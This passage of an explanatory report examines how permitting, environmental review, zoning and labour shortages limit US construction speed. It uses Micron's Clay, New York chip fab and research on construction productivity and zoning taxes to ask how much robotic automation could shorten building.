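# How law and regulation, as well as labour, limit the speed of building physical infrastructure

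## What has to happen before something is built?

Large construction projects in the United States need permission from several levels of government before work can begin. Zoning (local rules on what owners may build on a plot, including its use, height and density), environmental review and a long list of permits take up much of the time between a project's announcement and its opening, and opponents can challenge many of these decisions in court. If machines replaced every building worker, projects would still take much of the time they take now, because these legal steps would still be required.

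*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) forecasts that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, the economy would grow about eightfold while a builder waited three years for a permit.

### A chip factory in Clay, New York

Micron, an American memory-chip maker, is building a campus of four factories on about 1,377 acres in Clay, north of Syracuse. New York offers up to $10 billion in incentives for semiconductor plants, and the federal government awarded Micron up to $6.165 billion for its factories in New York and Idaho, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025). A builder without such government support would probably have had a harder time.

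Micron first needed control of the land. Onondaga County's industrial development agency had spent decades trying to fill an industrial park in Clay. In June 2023 Micron applied to lease the park and eventually buy it. The application also covered the possible use of eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for a public purpose in return for compensation. Clay's town board then had to decide on zoning amendments, special use permits and the closing of a town road, while planning boards in Clay and neighbouring Cicero had to approve new parcel boundaries.

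Environmental review is a study of a project's effects that the law requires before an agency decides. Micron needed one under federal law and another under New York law, and the county agency and the Department of Commerce combined them in a single document. They released a draft in June 2025. The final version was approved on 7 November, the local radio station WRVO (2025) reported. The department completed its decision to release the money on 16 December, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*, thirty months after the application to the county. Review did not take all of that time, because the department spent part of it judging Micron's request for funds, which it approved in December 2024.

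Under New York law, state and local agencies had to wait for the review before making their own discretionary decisions. The Department of Commerce's draft lists fourteen such agencies involved in approving or serving the project. ConstructConnect's *Micron Megafab Moves Toward Construction as State Environmental Permits Approved* reports that when the state's environmental regulator issued nine permits, the project still needed approvals from the town and the Army Corps of Engineers, which decides whether a builder may fill wetlands. Micron also had to clear trees by a deadline set to protect the Indiana bat. Permitting continued after groundbreaking, and in June 2026 the regulator, NYSDEC (2026), was still processing an application under its dam-safety rules.

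A factory also needs utility connections. National Grid, the local utility, planned to enlarge a substation by about ten acres and lay a 3.1-mile gas line, and the county planned a new industrial wastewater plant. The state's utility commission had to approve the transmission work.

Neighbors for a Better Micron and Jobs to Move America sued in January 2026. In their petition (Jobs to Move America, 2026), they ask a state court to find that the review broke New York law and to annul the permits based on it. They filed a second suit on 31 July over possible discharges of "forever chemicals" into the Oneida River, according to TechSpot's *Lawsuit claims Micron's $100 billion New York chip fab could discharge* (2026). The January suit did not stop Micron from pouring its first concrete in July, more than a quarter ahead of schedule, according to Obando's *Micron pours first concrete at $100B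 New York chip fab* (2026).

Construction of the first factory should run to mid-2028. Tom's Hardware's *Micron to begin work on $100 billion New York megafab imminently* estimates that installing a chip plant's tools then takes nine to 24 months. Micron now expects its first wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, in 2030, according to *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026).

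| Step at Clay | Labour | Materials | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site control | Negotiation, legal work | None | Owners' consent, or eminent domain |
| Zoning and site plan | Plans, hearings | None | Town board and planning boards |
| Environmental review | Surveys, drafting | None | County and federal lead agencies |
| Other permits | Applications, technical studies | None | State regulators, Army Corps of Engineers |
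| Grid, gas and water | Construction crews | Substation equipment, pipes | Utility commission, state and local agencies |
| Possible lawsuits | Lawyers, judges | None | A court can annul approvals |
| Construction | Construction crews | Steel, concrete, about nine million cubic yards of fill | Continued compliance with permits |
| Commissioning | Technicians, engineers | Chipmaking tools | Operating permits |

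At Clay, the physical work takes longer than the approvals did. Construction Dive reported that when Micron moved the opening of its first factory there from 2028 to 2030, it cited the usual construction times for new American chip plants. Micron was still waiting for permits at the time, which gave it some reason not to blame officials, but the schedule supports its explanation.

The permission steps also include a good deal of ordinary work that faster workers could shorten, but the rules set the length of other parts. The public had from late June to 11 August 2025 to comment on the Clay draft, and quicker drafting would not have brought the closing date forward. Manufacturing Today's *Micron $100B New York megafab faces growing local environmental pushback* (2026) reports that opponents complained of having only 32 business days to review 22,000 pages.

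### By-right and discretionary approval

How long approval takes depends heavily on whether officials can refuse it. Officials must grant by-right approval if a project meets written rules, but they can refuse, delay or attach conditions to discretionary approval case by case. Micron's zoning amendments were fully discretionary, because a town board is free to leave its zoning unchanged.

Californian law calls by-right review "ministerial". The *SB 9 Fact Sheet* from the state housing department (HCD) defines it as a process "involving no personal judgment by the public official" about the wisdom of the project. San Diego County compares a ministerial permit to checking items off a list, with no public hearing. A discretionary permit there requires professional judgment from staff, and often public comment and environmental review.

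Discretion over approvals lets local governments bargain with developers. Elmendorf and Duncheon (2023) trace this practice in California to the 1970s, when local governments in high-demand housing markets began using land-use regulation to negotiate the terms of individual projects. The state has since restricted it through the Housing Accountability Act, which requires a city to approve a housing project if a reasonable person could find that it complies with the applicable standards, even if other reasonable people would disagree.

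### Environmental review and the right to sue

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires federal agencies to evaluate the environmental effects of their proposed actions. It applies to a private project only when a federal agency takes some action on it, such as paying a grant or issuing a permit, and Micron needed both.

NIST describes three levels of environmental review. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that typically have no significant effects, so the agency does not have to do a longer study. An environmental assessment is a concise document for actions whose effects are unknown or unlikely to be significant. An environmental impact statement, the most demanding level, is a detailed study of the project and its reasonable alternatives, after which the agency issues a formal record of decision.

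NEPA governs how an agency makes a decision but doesn't dictate the result, so an agency may find that a project would cause serious harm and still approve it. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, includes a clause stating that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome".

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) applies to state agencies and local governments. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *AB 3122*, an agency that plans to carry out or approve a project must prepare an environmental impact report if the project may have a significant effect on the environment. If the agency finds that the project will have no such effect, it must adopt a "negative declaration" instead. Because cities and counties approve most buildings, CEQA can apply to an ordinary apartment block even when no federal agency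 is involved.

CEQA covers only discretionary approvals because, as Legal Planet's *CEQA and Local Land Use Regulations* (2018) explains, no study could change the decision where clear local rules already settle what a developer may do. A city can therefore take a type of project out of CEQA by making its approval by-right. New York's equivalent, the statute at issue in the first Clay lawsuit, also directs agencies to limit harm as far as practicable.

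Until December 2026, anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a federal agency's action could sue over a NEPA review within six years if they could show an actual or imminent injury. Plaintiffs could rely on an issue that someone else had raised in comments (Bookbinder, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026). A federal law that took effect on 3 December narrows these rights and shortens the deadline to 150 days (Joule Post, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026). The Clay suits are in state court and rest on New York law, so the new limits on NEPA cases do not determine their outcome.

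### Four ways a rule can bind

A rule can constrain a builder by adding cost, adding waiting time, limiting how much can be built, or forbidding the project. Cheap, fast machine labour would help much more with some of these constraints than with others.

Cost is the easiest obstacle to overcome. The plan for Clay includes noise barriers and enclosures around rooftop equipment. Automation would make both cheaper, and a profitable enough project can pay for them anyway. Waiting time is harder to overcome, because faster crews don't help until the wait is over.

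An approval cap is a legal limit on how much anyone may build in a place or period, whatever the demand. A height limit caps building on a single plot, and a yearly quota of building permits caps it across a town. Builders who work faster reach the cap sooner but cannot exceed it. A prohibition bars a kind of building altogether. It may be permanent, as when a residential zone excludes factories, or temporary, as with a moratorium, which legally halts applications or permits for one kind of project. One rule can limit building in several ways. A wetlands permit costs money and takes time, and if the Army Corps refuses it, the builder faces a ban.

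Uncertainty about approval aggravates all four. A developer who needs discretionary approval has to pay for designs and studies before knowing which conditions officials will attach, how long they will take, how much they will allow or whether they will agree at all. If an application costs $10 million and half of all applications fail, developers spend an average of $20 million on applications for each approved project. They therefore never apply to build some projects that could have covered $10 million but not $20 million. Uncertain timing also makes planning harder. A builder who faces a fixed two-year wait can order equipment for the day it ends, but one who may wait anywhere from one to six years cannot safely do so.

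### What the rules protect

Without regulation, a project's owner might not pay for the harm it does to people who live nearby. At Clay, construction will permanently remove wetlands and streams, and according to the Department of Commerce's draft, extra traffic noise would remain significant even after mitigation. Permits for air emissions and wastewater limit what a plant may release, and safety codes protect the people inside it. Zoning gives homeowners some assurance about what may be built next door. Eminent domain procedures protect owners who do not want to sell.

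Public consent is harder to measure, but it is a large part of the case for review. Bookbinder argues that the NEPA process gives environmental groups time to organise and inform the public, and that a faster process leaves them less time to do so. On this view, some of the waiting is itself a protection. Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter from legal scholars opposing the new federal law, add that reviews were already getting faster. The median environmental impact statement took 2.2 years in 2024, 28% less than in 2020, and they expect further cuts to add little speed while doing lasting harm to communities.

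### How much time faster building would save

A hypothetical project has a permitting wait, the time between applying for permission and being legally free to build, of 4.5 years. Construction then takes 2 years, for a total of 6.5. If machines built ten times faster, construction would take 0.2 years and the total would fall to 4.7, a saving of 1.8 years, or 28%.

If permitting takes time *P* and building takes time *B*, building *s* times faster cuts the total from *P* + *B* to *P* + *B*/*s*. Even if *s* is very large, the saving cannot exceed *B*/(*P* + *B*) of the original total, which is 31% in this example.

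The time saved depends heavily on how long permitting takes. The White House puts the average permitting review for an energy project at 4.5 years, as Joule Post reports. With the 2.2-year median that Camacho and colleagues cite for impact statements, the same tenfold speed-up in the work after the review would cut the total from 4.2 years to 2.4, a saving of 43%. The saving would be larger in Clay. If we count 2.5 years from Micron's application to the federal decision and roughly 4.5 years from then to the first wafers, working ten times as fast after the decision would cut the total from seven years to about three, a saving of nearly 60%.

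These calculations assume that building starts only when the approvals end, and that automation leaves approvals as slow as they are today. Real projects partly overlap the two, as Micron did when it broke ground with a permit still pending. Even so, once building is ten times faster, approvals take up most of the total time, at 96% in the first example, 92% with the shorter review and about 85% at Clay.

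## Is labour the main limit on construction?

American contractors report that workers are hard to find, and homebuilding has fallen in places that lost them. If this shortage were the main limit on construction, machines that replaced the missing workers would remove most of the problem. But the shortage explains much less of construction's long slowdown. American builders need about as many hours of work per square foot of housing as they did in the 1960s, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to land-use rules and how much to the nature of building work.

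### Contractors short of workers

According to the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 87% of construction firms have openings for hourly craft workers, such as electricians and concrete workers, and a quarter of firms have eleven or more of these jobs unfilled. The trade association surveyed 1,830 people at construction firms in July and August 2026. Electricians are the hardest craft workers to find, and 81% of firms with openings for them reported difficulty filling those jobs. Half of all respondents said the available candidates lacked the necessary skills, certificates or licences.

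About 28% of respondents had worked on a data centre in the past year, and 58% of firms reporting on the effects of these projects said the work had increased competition for skilled workers. More than half of all firms gave hourly workers a bigger raise than the year before.

In the same survey, 42% of respondents said a shortage of workers had delayed projects, making it the most commonly cited cause. Shortages of electrical equipment came second, at 29%, and 26% cited government delays, such as missing approvals or inspectors.

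These answers probably understate the legal limits. Many contractors join a project only once its owner is fairly sure it can go ahead, so they never see the projects that officials refused or developers never proposed. The percentages also count the firms that had each kind of delay but do not measure how long the delays lasted. The labour shortage is also uneven. Over the past year, 37% of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5%, slightly more than the 34% that had expanded it by at least that much.

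### What happened when workers left

Stronger evidence that labour limits building comes from a deportation programme. *Cracking Down, Pricing Up* (Howard, Wang and Zhang, 2024) studies Secure Communities, which automatically passed the fingerprints of people arrested by local police to federal immigration authorities. The programme led to about 306,000 deportations by September 2013. The government lacked the resources to start everywhere at once, so it began with a few counties in late 2008 and reached the last ones in January 2013. This allowed the paper to compare counties that had the programme with counties in the same region that did not have it yet, before and after each launch.

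This comparison would mislead if the programme had started first in places where building was about to collapse anyway. The order was not random, since counties on the Mexican border or with large Hispanic populations tended to come first. But neither a county's recent growth in building nor its rise in house prices from 2001 to 2007 predicted an early launch. Total population did not fall after the launches, so a loss of residents does not explain why builders put up fewer homes.

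The table gives the estimates for an average county of about 500,000 people.

| Outcome | Change | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born construction workers with little education | 1,296 fewer | 2 |
| Homes permitted, running total | 2,578 fewer | 3 |
| New homes built, running total | Nearly 2,000 fewer | 3 |
| Price of a new home of the same quality | 18% higher | 3 |
| Price of existing homes | 10% higher | 3 |
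| Construction wages | 4.6% higher | 3 |

The county lost roughly a year's worth of homebuilding. The programme changed no building rules, so permits probably fell because builders applied for fewer.

American-born workers took only some of the vacant lower-skilled jobs, and the average county also lost just over 1,300 higher-skilled construction workers within two years, 73% of them born in the United States. Howard and colleagues suggest that lower-skilled and higher-skilled workers depend on each other. If a builder cannot find people to frame a house, electricians and plumbers have no work to do on it.

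The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Across the 331 larger counties with detailed workforce data, the estimates imply a loss of about 425,000 foreign-born construction workers with little education, well above the number of people the programme deported nationwide from all occupations. Only 9–12% of foreign-born people with little education worked in construction. If the same was true of the people deported, the programme directly removed only about 28,000 to 37,000 construction workers. The rest of the 425,000 must have changed trades, stopped working or left the area, unless the estimate is too high. The study also covers the years after the housing crash, so it is hard to say how much builders would have built without the programme.

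A newer study, *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0* (Cox and East, 2026), finds a similar pattern among workers. Immigration arrests rose across the United States in 2025, but much more suddenly in some areas than in others. Comparing these areas, the study found that employment fell by 4% among likely undocumented immigrants who stayed in the country and worked in construction, farming, manufacturing or wholesale trade. American-born workers gained no jobs overall, and American-born men with no more than a high-school education lost some. The study did not measure construction output.

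Together the two studies make a good case that labour limits construction over a few years. Over several decades, higher wages and training can bring more people into the trades, so a labour shortage is less likely to explain a slowdown that has lasted since about 1970.

### The long stagnation in output per worker

More workers do not always build more homes. Canada employs more construction workers than ever, yet completes far fewer homes a year than it did decades ago, according to *More Hammers Fewer Homes* (Haider, Ranxha and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites estimates from the national housing agency that Canada would build well over 350,000 homes a year, instead of about 250,000, if productivity had stayed near its 1990s level.

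Construction productivity in the United States is usually measured as value added per worker, which is what builders earn from their output, minus what they pay for materials and services, divided by the number of workers. On this measure, construction roughly kept pace with the rest of the economy in the 1950s and 1960s but has declined since (Conversable Economist, *Why Is Productivity Falling in the US Construction Sector*, 2025). The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson put the fall at 40% between 1970 and 2020. Manufacturing productivity quadrupled over the same period (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, 2023).

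Goolsbee and Syverson's paper, *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, also finds that states with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of national construction, and if anything their share shrank. In many industries, efficient producers take business from inefficient ones, which raises average productivity. Land-use rules could prevent this in construction by stopping builders from expanding where they are most productive, but so could other obstacles.

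Some of the measured decline in construction productivity may not be real. Economists adjust spending for inflation to compare output across decades, and a price index that rises too fast makes output look too small. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) notes that much of the decline Goolsbee and Syverson measured comes from their use of an official construction price index that rose much faster than others. Goldman Sachs' *Why Has Productivity in the US Construction Industry Stagnated* estimates that productivity fell by 1.0% a year from 1990 to 2024 on the official figures, but by only 0.3% a year after correcting for likely errors, such as uncounted improvements in housing quality.

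Measuring productivity in hours of labour avoids the problem of price indexes. A government study that Potter cites found that building 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labour in 1962 and 82 in 1969. Modern estimates are about 86.5 hours. Today's houses have to withstand stronger winds and earthquakes and contain more equipment, so some of those hours go into a better building. Studies of individual tasks, such as framing a wall, disagree. One found that productivity rose on average across 200 tasks between 1976 and 1998, while Potter's study of 40 tasks found no average improvement. Overall, productivity seems to have been roughly flat, which is still a very poor record compared with manufacturing.

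### How land-use rules could keep builders small

Local rules are one explanation for stagnant productivity in construction. In a revised version of their paper, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) report that the number of homes built per construction worker was flat from 1900 to 1940, rose quickly after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970. It is now close to its 1930s level, according to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*, while the number of cars built per car worker rose from 4.8 a year in 1939 to around 25 by 2020. D'Amico and colleagues argue that the post-war boom shows that nothing about construction makes progress impossible. Their best available measures of land-use regulation rose at about the time the boom ended.

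Their theory works in steps:

1. Local land-use controls limit the size of projects. Approval can take years of negotiation with residents, and it is often easier to get for something small.
2. Small projects keep firms small, because a manager can supervise only so many sites. Two projects of a hundred houses each are easier to run than a hundred projects of two.
3. Small firms miss out on economies of scale and have little reason to invest in better methods. Suppose a new method costs $1 million to develop and saves $1,000 on each home. It pays for itself at a firm that will build 2,000 homes with it, but not at one that will build 50.

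Many other kinds of regulation favour large firms. An expensive licence, for example, keeps out small competitors and leaves more customers for the companies that can afford it. Those companies may charge more, but they can also spread the cost of new technology over more sales. Limits on the size of each project raise costs without this benefit.

The evidence fits each step reasonably well. In the 2023 version of their paper, D'Amico and colleagues reported on a sample of 3,600 plots that developers bought for single-family housing between 2013 and 2018. The median plot covered seven acres, and almost none covered more than 1,000. Firms with fewer than five employees accounted for almost 40% of jobs in building new single-family houses, compared with 2% of jobs in manufacturing. Homebuilders with at least 500 employees produced six times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than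 20.

Builders were also smaller in places where local governments regulated land use more tightly. D'Amico and colleagues measured this regulation with an index and compared places about as far apart on it as Atlanta and San Francisco. In the stricter places, the average building construction business took in 12% less revenue, and the share of workers at large firms was more than a third lower.

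The Cato Institute brief *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, based on the same research, reports that patents per employee soared in manufacturing after 1970 but declined in construction. Manufacturers also spend at least ten times as large a share of their revenue on research and development as construction firms do.

All of this evidence is correlational, and large builders may be large because they are productive, since efficient firms tend to grow. D'Amico and colleagues assume that half of the link between size and productivity is causal, and estimate that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if they were as large as manufacturers. The estimate depends heavily on the causal share, which nobody has measured. The 2023 version of the paper put the gain at 91% with the same assumption, and at 18% if only a tenth of the link was causal.

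Even a 60% productivity gain would leave most of the gap with manufacturing. If the whole industry achieved it, and productivity did fall by 40% after 1970, construction would return to 96% of its 1970 level, whereas manufacturing is at about 400% of its own.

Roads became more expensive at about the same time, so whatever changed was not confined to housing. The real cost of building a mile of American highway tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to research by Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow that D'Amico and colleagues cite. Federal environmental review began during those years and plausibly contributed, but the timing alone cannot show how much of the increase it caused.

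### Potter's objection

Brian Potter, an infrastructure researcher at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, doubts that rules are the main cause. Construction productivity has stagnated in many countries that do not share America's land-use laws. The problem also seems to be older than those laws, as building costs have nearly always risen at least as fast as other prices since around 1900, when the records begin.

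Potter instead points to the lack of repetition in construction. Factories become efficient by repeating the same operations many times, but building sites differ in shape, slope, soil and climate. Production runs are also short. Americans buy about one million new single-family houses a year, compared with 15 million cars and 100 million smartphones, and most other types of building sell in far smaller numbers. Regulation adds to the differences between projects, since the United States has around 20,000 permitting jurisdictions with different requirements, but sites would still differ physically if the rules were uniform.

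Building parts of houses in factories has not solved the problem. The parts are bulky, so a factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive. It has to make the parts strong enough to survive the journey, and a crew then has to join them on site. These extra costs use up much of what the factory saves.

Potter saw this at Katerra, a well-funded start-up that planned to transform construction with factory-made buildings. He told O'Shaughnessy in *How to Fix America's Building Problem* that the company kept redesigning its products because they cost too much, and that it tried to get rid of a huge timber-panel plant almost as soon as the plant opened. Katerra later went bankrupt, but it had also hired thousands of people before it knew what it could sell, and the pandemic hurt it, so its failure is weak evidence about factory building in general. Goldman Sachs reports that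 factory-made components went into about a third of new American homes at their peak between 1960 and 1970, compared with 5% now. Their share fell in the decades when land-use rules tightened, which fits the theory of D'Amico and colleagues at least as well as Potter's.

A second criticism is that two changes could have cut the number of homes built per worker by more than half even if productivity stayed the same. New American houses have grown from about 1,500 to more than 2,500 square feet, and larger houses take longer to build. Renovation's share of residential construction spending has also roughly doubled since 1970, to nearly half, and renovation employs builders without adding homes. These changes weaken the evidence for a collapse in productivity after 1970, although other measures also show stagnation.

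Yield PRO's *Is land-use regulation holding back construction productivity?* gives the example of Levitt and Sons, which mass-produced whole suburbs after the Second World War but was not necessarily more efficient than firms that built a few hundred houses a year. If it wasn't, large projects may save less than D'Amico and colleagues suppose. But a firm that builds a few hundred houses a year is still much larger than most homebuilders today. Both views could be partly right if scale helps a great deal up to a few hundred houses a year and very little after that.

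Regulation could still be partly to blame even though construction has stagnated in so many countries, because many of them may have tightened their rules. Goldman Sachs compared countries and found that productivity grew more slowly where regulation increased more, and that approval delays slowed it most. It estimates that tighter regulation has reduced productivity growth in American construction by 0.7 percentage points a year since the 1960s. Over 60 years, that would leave output per worker about a third lower than it would otherwise have been. D'Amico and colleagues' 60% estimate implies a similar loss. Both estimates are rough, and the 60% figure measures the effect of firms being small, which regulation only partly explains.

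Goldman Sachs also attributes only 0.8 percentage points of annual growth in construction to new technology, compared with 1 to 1.3 points in other industries. Potter is probably right that construction would have lagged behind manufacturing under any rules, but the rules seem to have slowed it further, and more so in the United States than elsewhere.

### What automation would change

Machines that could do every building job would end the labour shortages that contractors report. An employer who needed 50 electricians could buy or rent machines instead of waiting for people to qualify, and immigration policy would no longer affect how many homes a county builds.

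If robots did all the work on site, the price of a new single-family house would fall by only about 30%, before counting the cost of the robots. According to Potter, construction makes up about 60% of the price, and labour is about half of that. The rest of the price goes to materials, land and other expenses. Automation could also make materials cheaper, but lumber, drywall and concrete already come from efficient factories.

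Automation might also solve some of the problems that Potter describes. Sufficiently capable robots could work on uneven sites, as human crews can but a fixed production line can't, and they wouldn't need each building to be identical. If AI systems could supervise a hundred small sites as easily as two large ones, small projects would no longer force firms to stay small. A robot maker could also spread the cost of a new method over thousands of customers, so a builder of ten houses a year could benefit from research it could never afford itself. Much of the productivity that D'Amico and colleagues think land-use rules have destroyed could then return, even if the rules stayed in place.

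Robots would still have to build what the law requires. Many American building codes prescribe how to build something instead of how well it must perform. For example, most American apartment buildings need two stairways, while many European ones have only one. Rules like this add work and materials, however cheap labour is.

Building codes also delay the use of new methods. Standards bodies typically update the national model codes every three to five years, and states then take more time to adopt the updates. The model code took more than a decade to allow tall buildings made of heavy timber, and some states still use editions from 2012 and 2015. Even if an AI quickly invented a cheaper way to build walls, the codes could delay its use in the same way.

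Finally, cheaper labour would not remove caps on how many homes can be approved. In expensive cities where homes sell for much more than construction and land would cost if building were freely allowed, cheaper labour would make each new home more profitable but would not let builders add more of them.

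## Why do expensive cities build so few homes?

Los Angeles and Detroit both add few homes. In the 2010s the housing stock grew by about 0.5% a year in metropolitan Los Angeles and 0.1% in metropolitan Detroit (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2025, *America's Housing Supply Problem*). Demand is weak in Detroit, where house prices are close to their level in 2000. In Los Angeles, prices after inflation have more than doubled since 2000 and more than quadrupled since 1975. Demand there is plainly strong, so something other than weak demand must be holding builders back.

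### The price–cost test

Where anyone may build, competition pushes the price of a home towards the cost of construction plus land. If homes sell for much more than that, builders put up more until the extra supply brings the price back down. The price–cost gap is the difference between what a building sells for and what its construction and land would cost if building were freely allowed. This gap can open for a few years because building takes time, but a gap that lasts for decades suggests that builders cannot get permission.

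In earlier work, Glaeser and Gyourko set the cost of a detached house at 1.4625 times its construction cost. They assumed that land makes up a fifth of the combined cost of land and construction, then added 17% for the builder's overheads and profit. A house that costs $200,000 to construct therefore needs $50,000 of land, and the 17% brings the total to $292,500. If similar houses nearby sell for $300,000, the test shows no sign of a legal limit on building. If they sell for $800,000, a builder who could add one more house would earn $507,500 on top of a normal profit.

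*Ed Glaeser*, a hostile review of this work from Fresh Economic Thinking, objects that the benchmark assumes an unregulated city would contain only detached houses, all selling at the same multiple of construction cost. The criticism is fair, because land near the ocean or a cluster of well-paid jobs would be expensive under any law, and a fixed allowance for land counts that natural scarcity as an effect of regulation. A better test would compare the prices of land in the same place with and without permission to build.

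### What permission to build is worth

Building permits have no price of their own because owners never trade them separately from land and structures (Soltas and Gruber, 2026). But economists can infer the value of permission by comparing the price of a vacant plot on which a builder may put a house with the amount that extra land adds to the price of an existing house in the same neighbourhood. The extra land makes the garden bigger but brings no right to build a second home.

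Suppose a buildable quarter-acre sells for $500,000, while an extra quarter-acre of garden adds only $100,000 to the price of a house. Both pieces of land have the same weather, schools and commute, so location cannot explain the $400,000 difference. If the law allowed it, owners of large gardens would sell parts of them to builders until the two prices roughly matched. Economists call this difference a "zoning tax", although no government collects it.

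In *The Impact of Local Residential Land Use Restrictions on Land Values*, Gyourko and Krimmel (2020) estimated zoning taxes from vacant plots that builders bought for single-family houses between 2013 and 2018.

| Metropolitan area | Zoning tax on a quarter-acre plot |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | Over $400,000 |
| Los Angeles, New York, Seattle | $150,000–$200,000 |
| San Jose | Just over $100,000 |

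The zoning tax is often higher near the centre. Within 15 miles of the urban core, it is roughly $500,000 in New York, $400,000 in San Francisco and Chicago, and $300,000 in Seattle, according to City Journal's *The Zoning Tax*. The typical tax is two to four times the median household's yearly income in the San Francisco, Los Angeles, Seattle and New York areas, but a third of yearly income in Phoenix, according to *The Zoning Tax*, a summary by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing.

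In the 2021 version of the paper, Gyourko and Krimmel found that zoning taxes were higher in places that scored as stricter on the Wharton index, which rates local land-use rules from survey answers. The index uses no land or house prices, so high prices alone cannot have produced this correlation.

Some of the difference between the two land prices may reflect real costs. A buildable plot often has road access and sewer connections, and a strip of someone's garden may be the wrong shape for a house. These differences might explain a gap of tens of thousands of dollars but are unlikely to explain one of $400,000, and they exist in Phoenix too. The method is less helpful in dense districts, where the valuable permission is usually to build an apartment block and height limits matter more than the number of plots.

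### Waiting for approval in Los Angeles

The zoning tax measures the value of permission to build, but getting permission also takes time. *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply* (Gabriel and Kung, 2024) examines the timelines of every apartment project that the City of Los Angeles permitted between 2010 and 2022. CoStar, citing a 2023 version of the research written for a local business group, reports that projects took nearly four years on average, including a year and a half for approval. Even if everything after approval went ten times faster, the average project would still take about 1.75 years.

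Gabriel and Kung estimate that cutting the length and uncertainty of approval by 25% would raise the rate of housing production by at least 11.9%. This is a lower bound because it counts only the earlier completion of projects that developers had already started. Quicker, more predictable approval would also lead developers to start projects they now consider too risky. The 2023 version of the paper put the gain from both effects at 18,049 homes, 25.2% above the baseline of 71,532, according to GlobeSt's *Los Angeles Must Speed Approvals to Meet Housing Goals* (2023).

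That is a large response to saving about four and a half months. It is plausible if many projects are only just worth building, since developers pay interest on land while they wait and cannot be sure when the wait will end. The extra projects are the less certain part of the estimate, because nobody can observe a project that a developer never proposed. But they matter most in the long run, because finishing existing projects sooner gives the city only a one-off gain, unless developers use the time they save to start others.

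Even 25% more homes would leave Los Angeles far short of its target. The state requires almost 457,000 new homes by 2029, and LAist reported in 2023 that the city would have to build more than five times as fast to meet that goal. By April 2026, more than halfway through the period, the city had reached 17.8% of the goal, according to The Real Deal's *LA’s 17.8% resi progress lags state-mandated production as clock ticks* (2026). Faster approval helps only projects that the rules already allow, so a developer still cannot build an apartment block on a plot where the zoning permits only a house.

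### The cost to national output

Expensive housing also keeps workers out of cities where they would earn more. In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2019), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti estimated that strict limits on housing in places like New York and the San Francisco Bay Area lowered American economic growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. In their model, people move between cities until higher wages no longer make up for higher housing costs. If San Francisco allowed more homes, rents would fall, workers would arrive from less productive places, and national output would rise.

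The 36% figure is no longer reliable. The economist Brian Greaney reworked the calculation and found an effect of only 0.02% of GDP, according to a reader's comment on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter. The reader thought this was too low and roughly estimated that if 5% of Americans moved to places where they earned 5% more, output would rise by 0.25%. That is more than ten times Greaney's figure but still far below the original estimate.

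The basic mechanism still holds, because workers produce less when high rents keep them out of better-paid jobs. The size of the effect is unknown and could well be small. The dispute has little bearing on whether legal limits hold back homebuilding, since a rule can stop a city from adding homes without reducing national output very much.

### The case against supply limits

Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) challenge this view more directly in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*. They accept that supply and demand set house prices, but find that the usual measures of how tightly cities limit supply do not predict how those cities respond to rising demand.

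Their test relies on the elasticity of housing supply, the percentage by which the number of homes grows when prices rise by 1%. Suppose that demand for housing rises by 30% in both a strict city and a permissive one, and that each 1% rise in price reduces demand by 1%. If the strict city's elasticity is 0.5, its prices rise by 20% and its number of homes by 10%. If the permissive city's elasticity is 2, its prices rise by 10% and its number of homes by 20%. In general, prices grow by *D*/(*ψ* + *ε*) and the number of homes by *ψ* times as much, where *D* is the growth in demand, *ψ* is the supply elasticity and *ε* is the demand elasticity. The same growth in demand should therefore raise prices more, and add fewer homes, in strict cities than in permissive ones.

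Louie and colleagues used four well-known measures of limits on housing supply: an elasticity estimate that draws on terrain and regulation, a newer one built from neighbourhood data, the Wharton index, and land's share of property value. For each measure, they divided American metropolitan areas into a more constrained half and a less constrained half. They then compared how prices and the number of homes in each half grew from 2000 to 2020 as residents' total income grew.

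The constrained and unconstrained halves responded almost identically to income growth. In both, an extra percentage point of yearly income growth went with 0.5 to 0.6 points of extra growth in house prices. Growth in the number of homes didn't differ consistently either. The Wharton index showed a small difference in the expected direction, but it disappeared when areas with little growth were excluded. The estimated supply elasticity was about one in both halves. Rents followed the same pattern, as did data going back to 1980.

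San Francisco and Houston illustrate the result. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Louie and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 2000 to 2020, real house prices in San Francisco grew by about 2.4% a year and real income per person by 2.2%. In Houston, prices grew by 1% a year and incomes by 0.83%. Prices rose slightly faster than incomes in both places, as one would expect if the two cities had the same supply elasticity.

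Louie and colleagues expect that a new technique that made construction much cheaper would lead to more homes and lower prices. If supply responds in the same way everywhere, cheap robot labour should add homes in San Francisco about as readily as in Houston. If the zoning tax is a better guide to what limits building, cheap labour would mainly raise builders' profits in San Francisco.

### The critics and their answers

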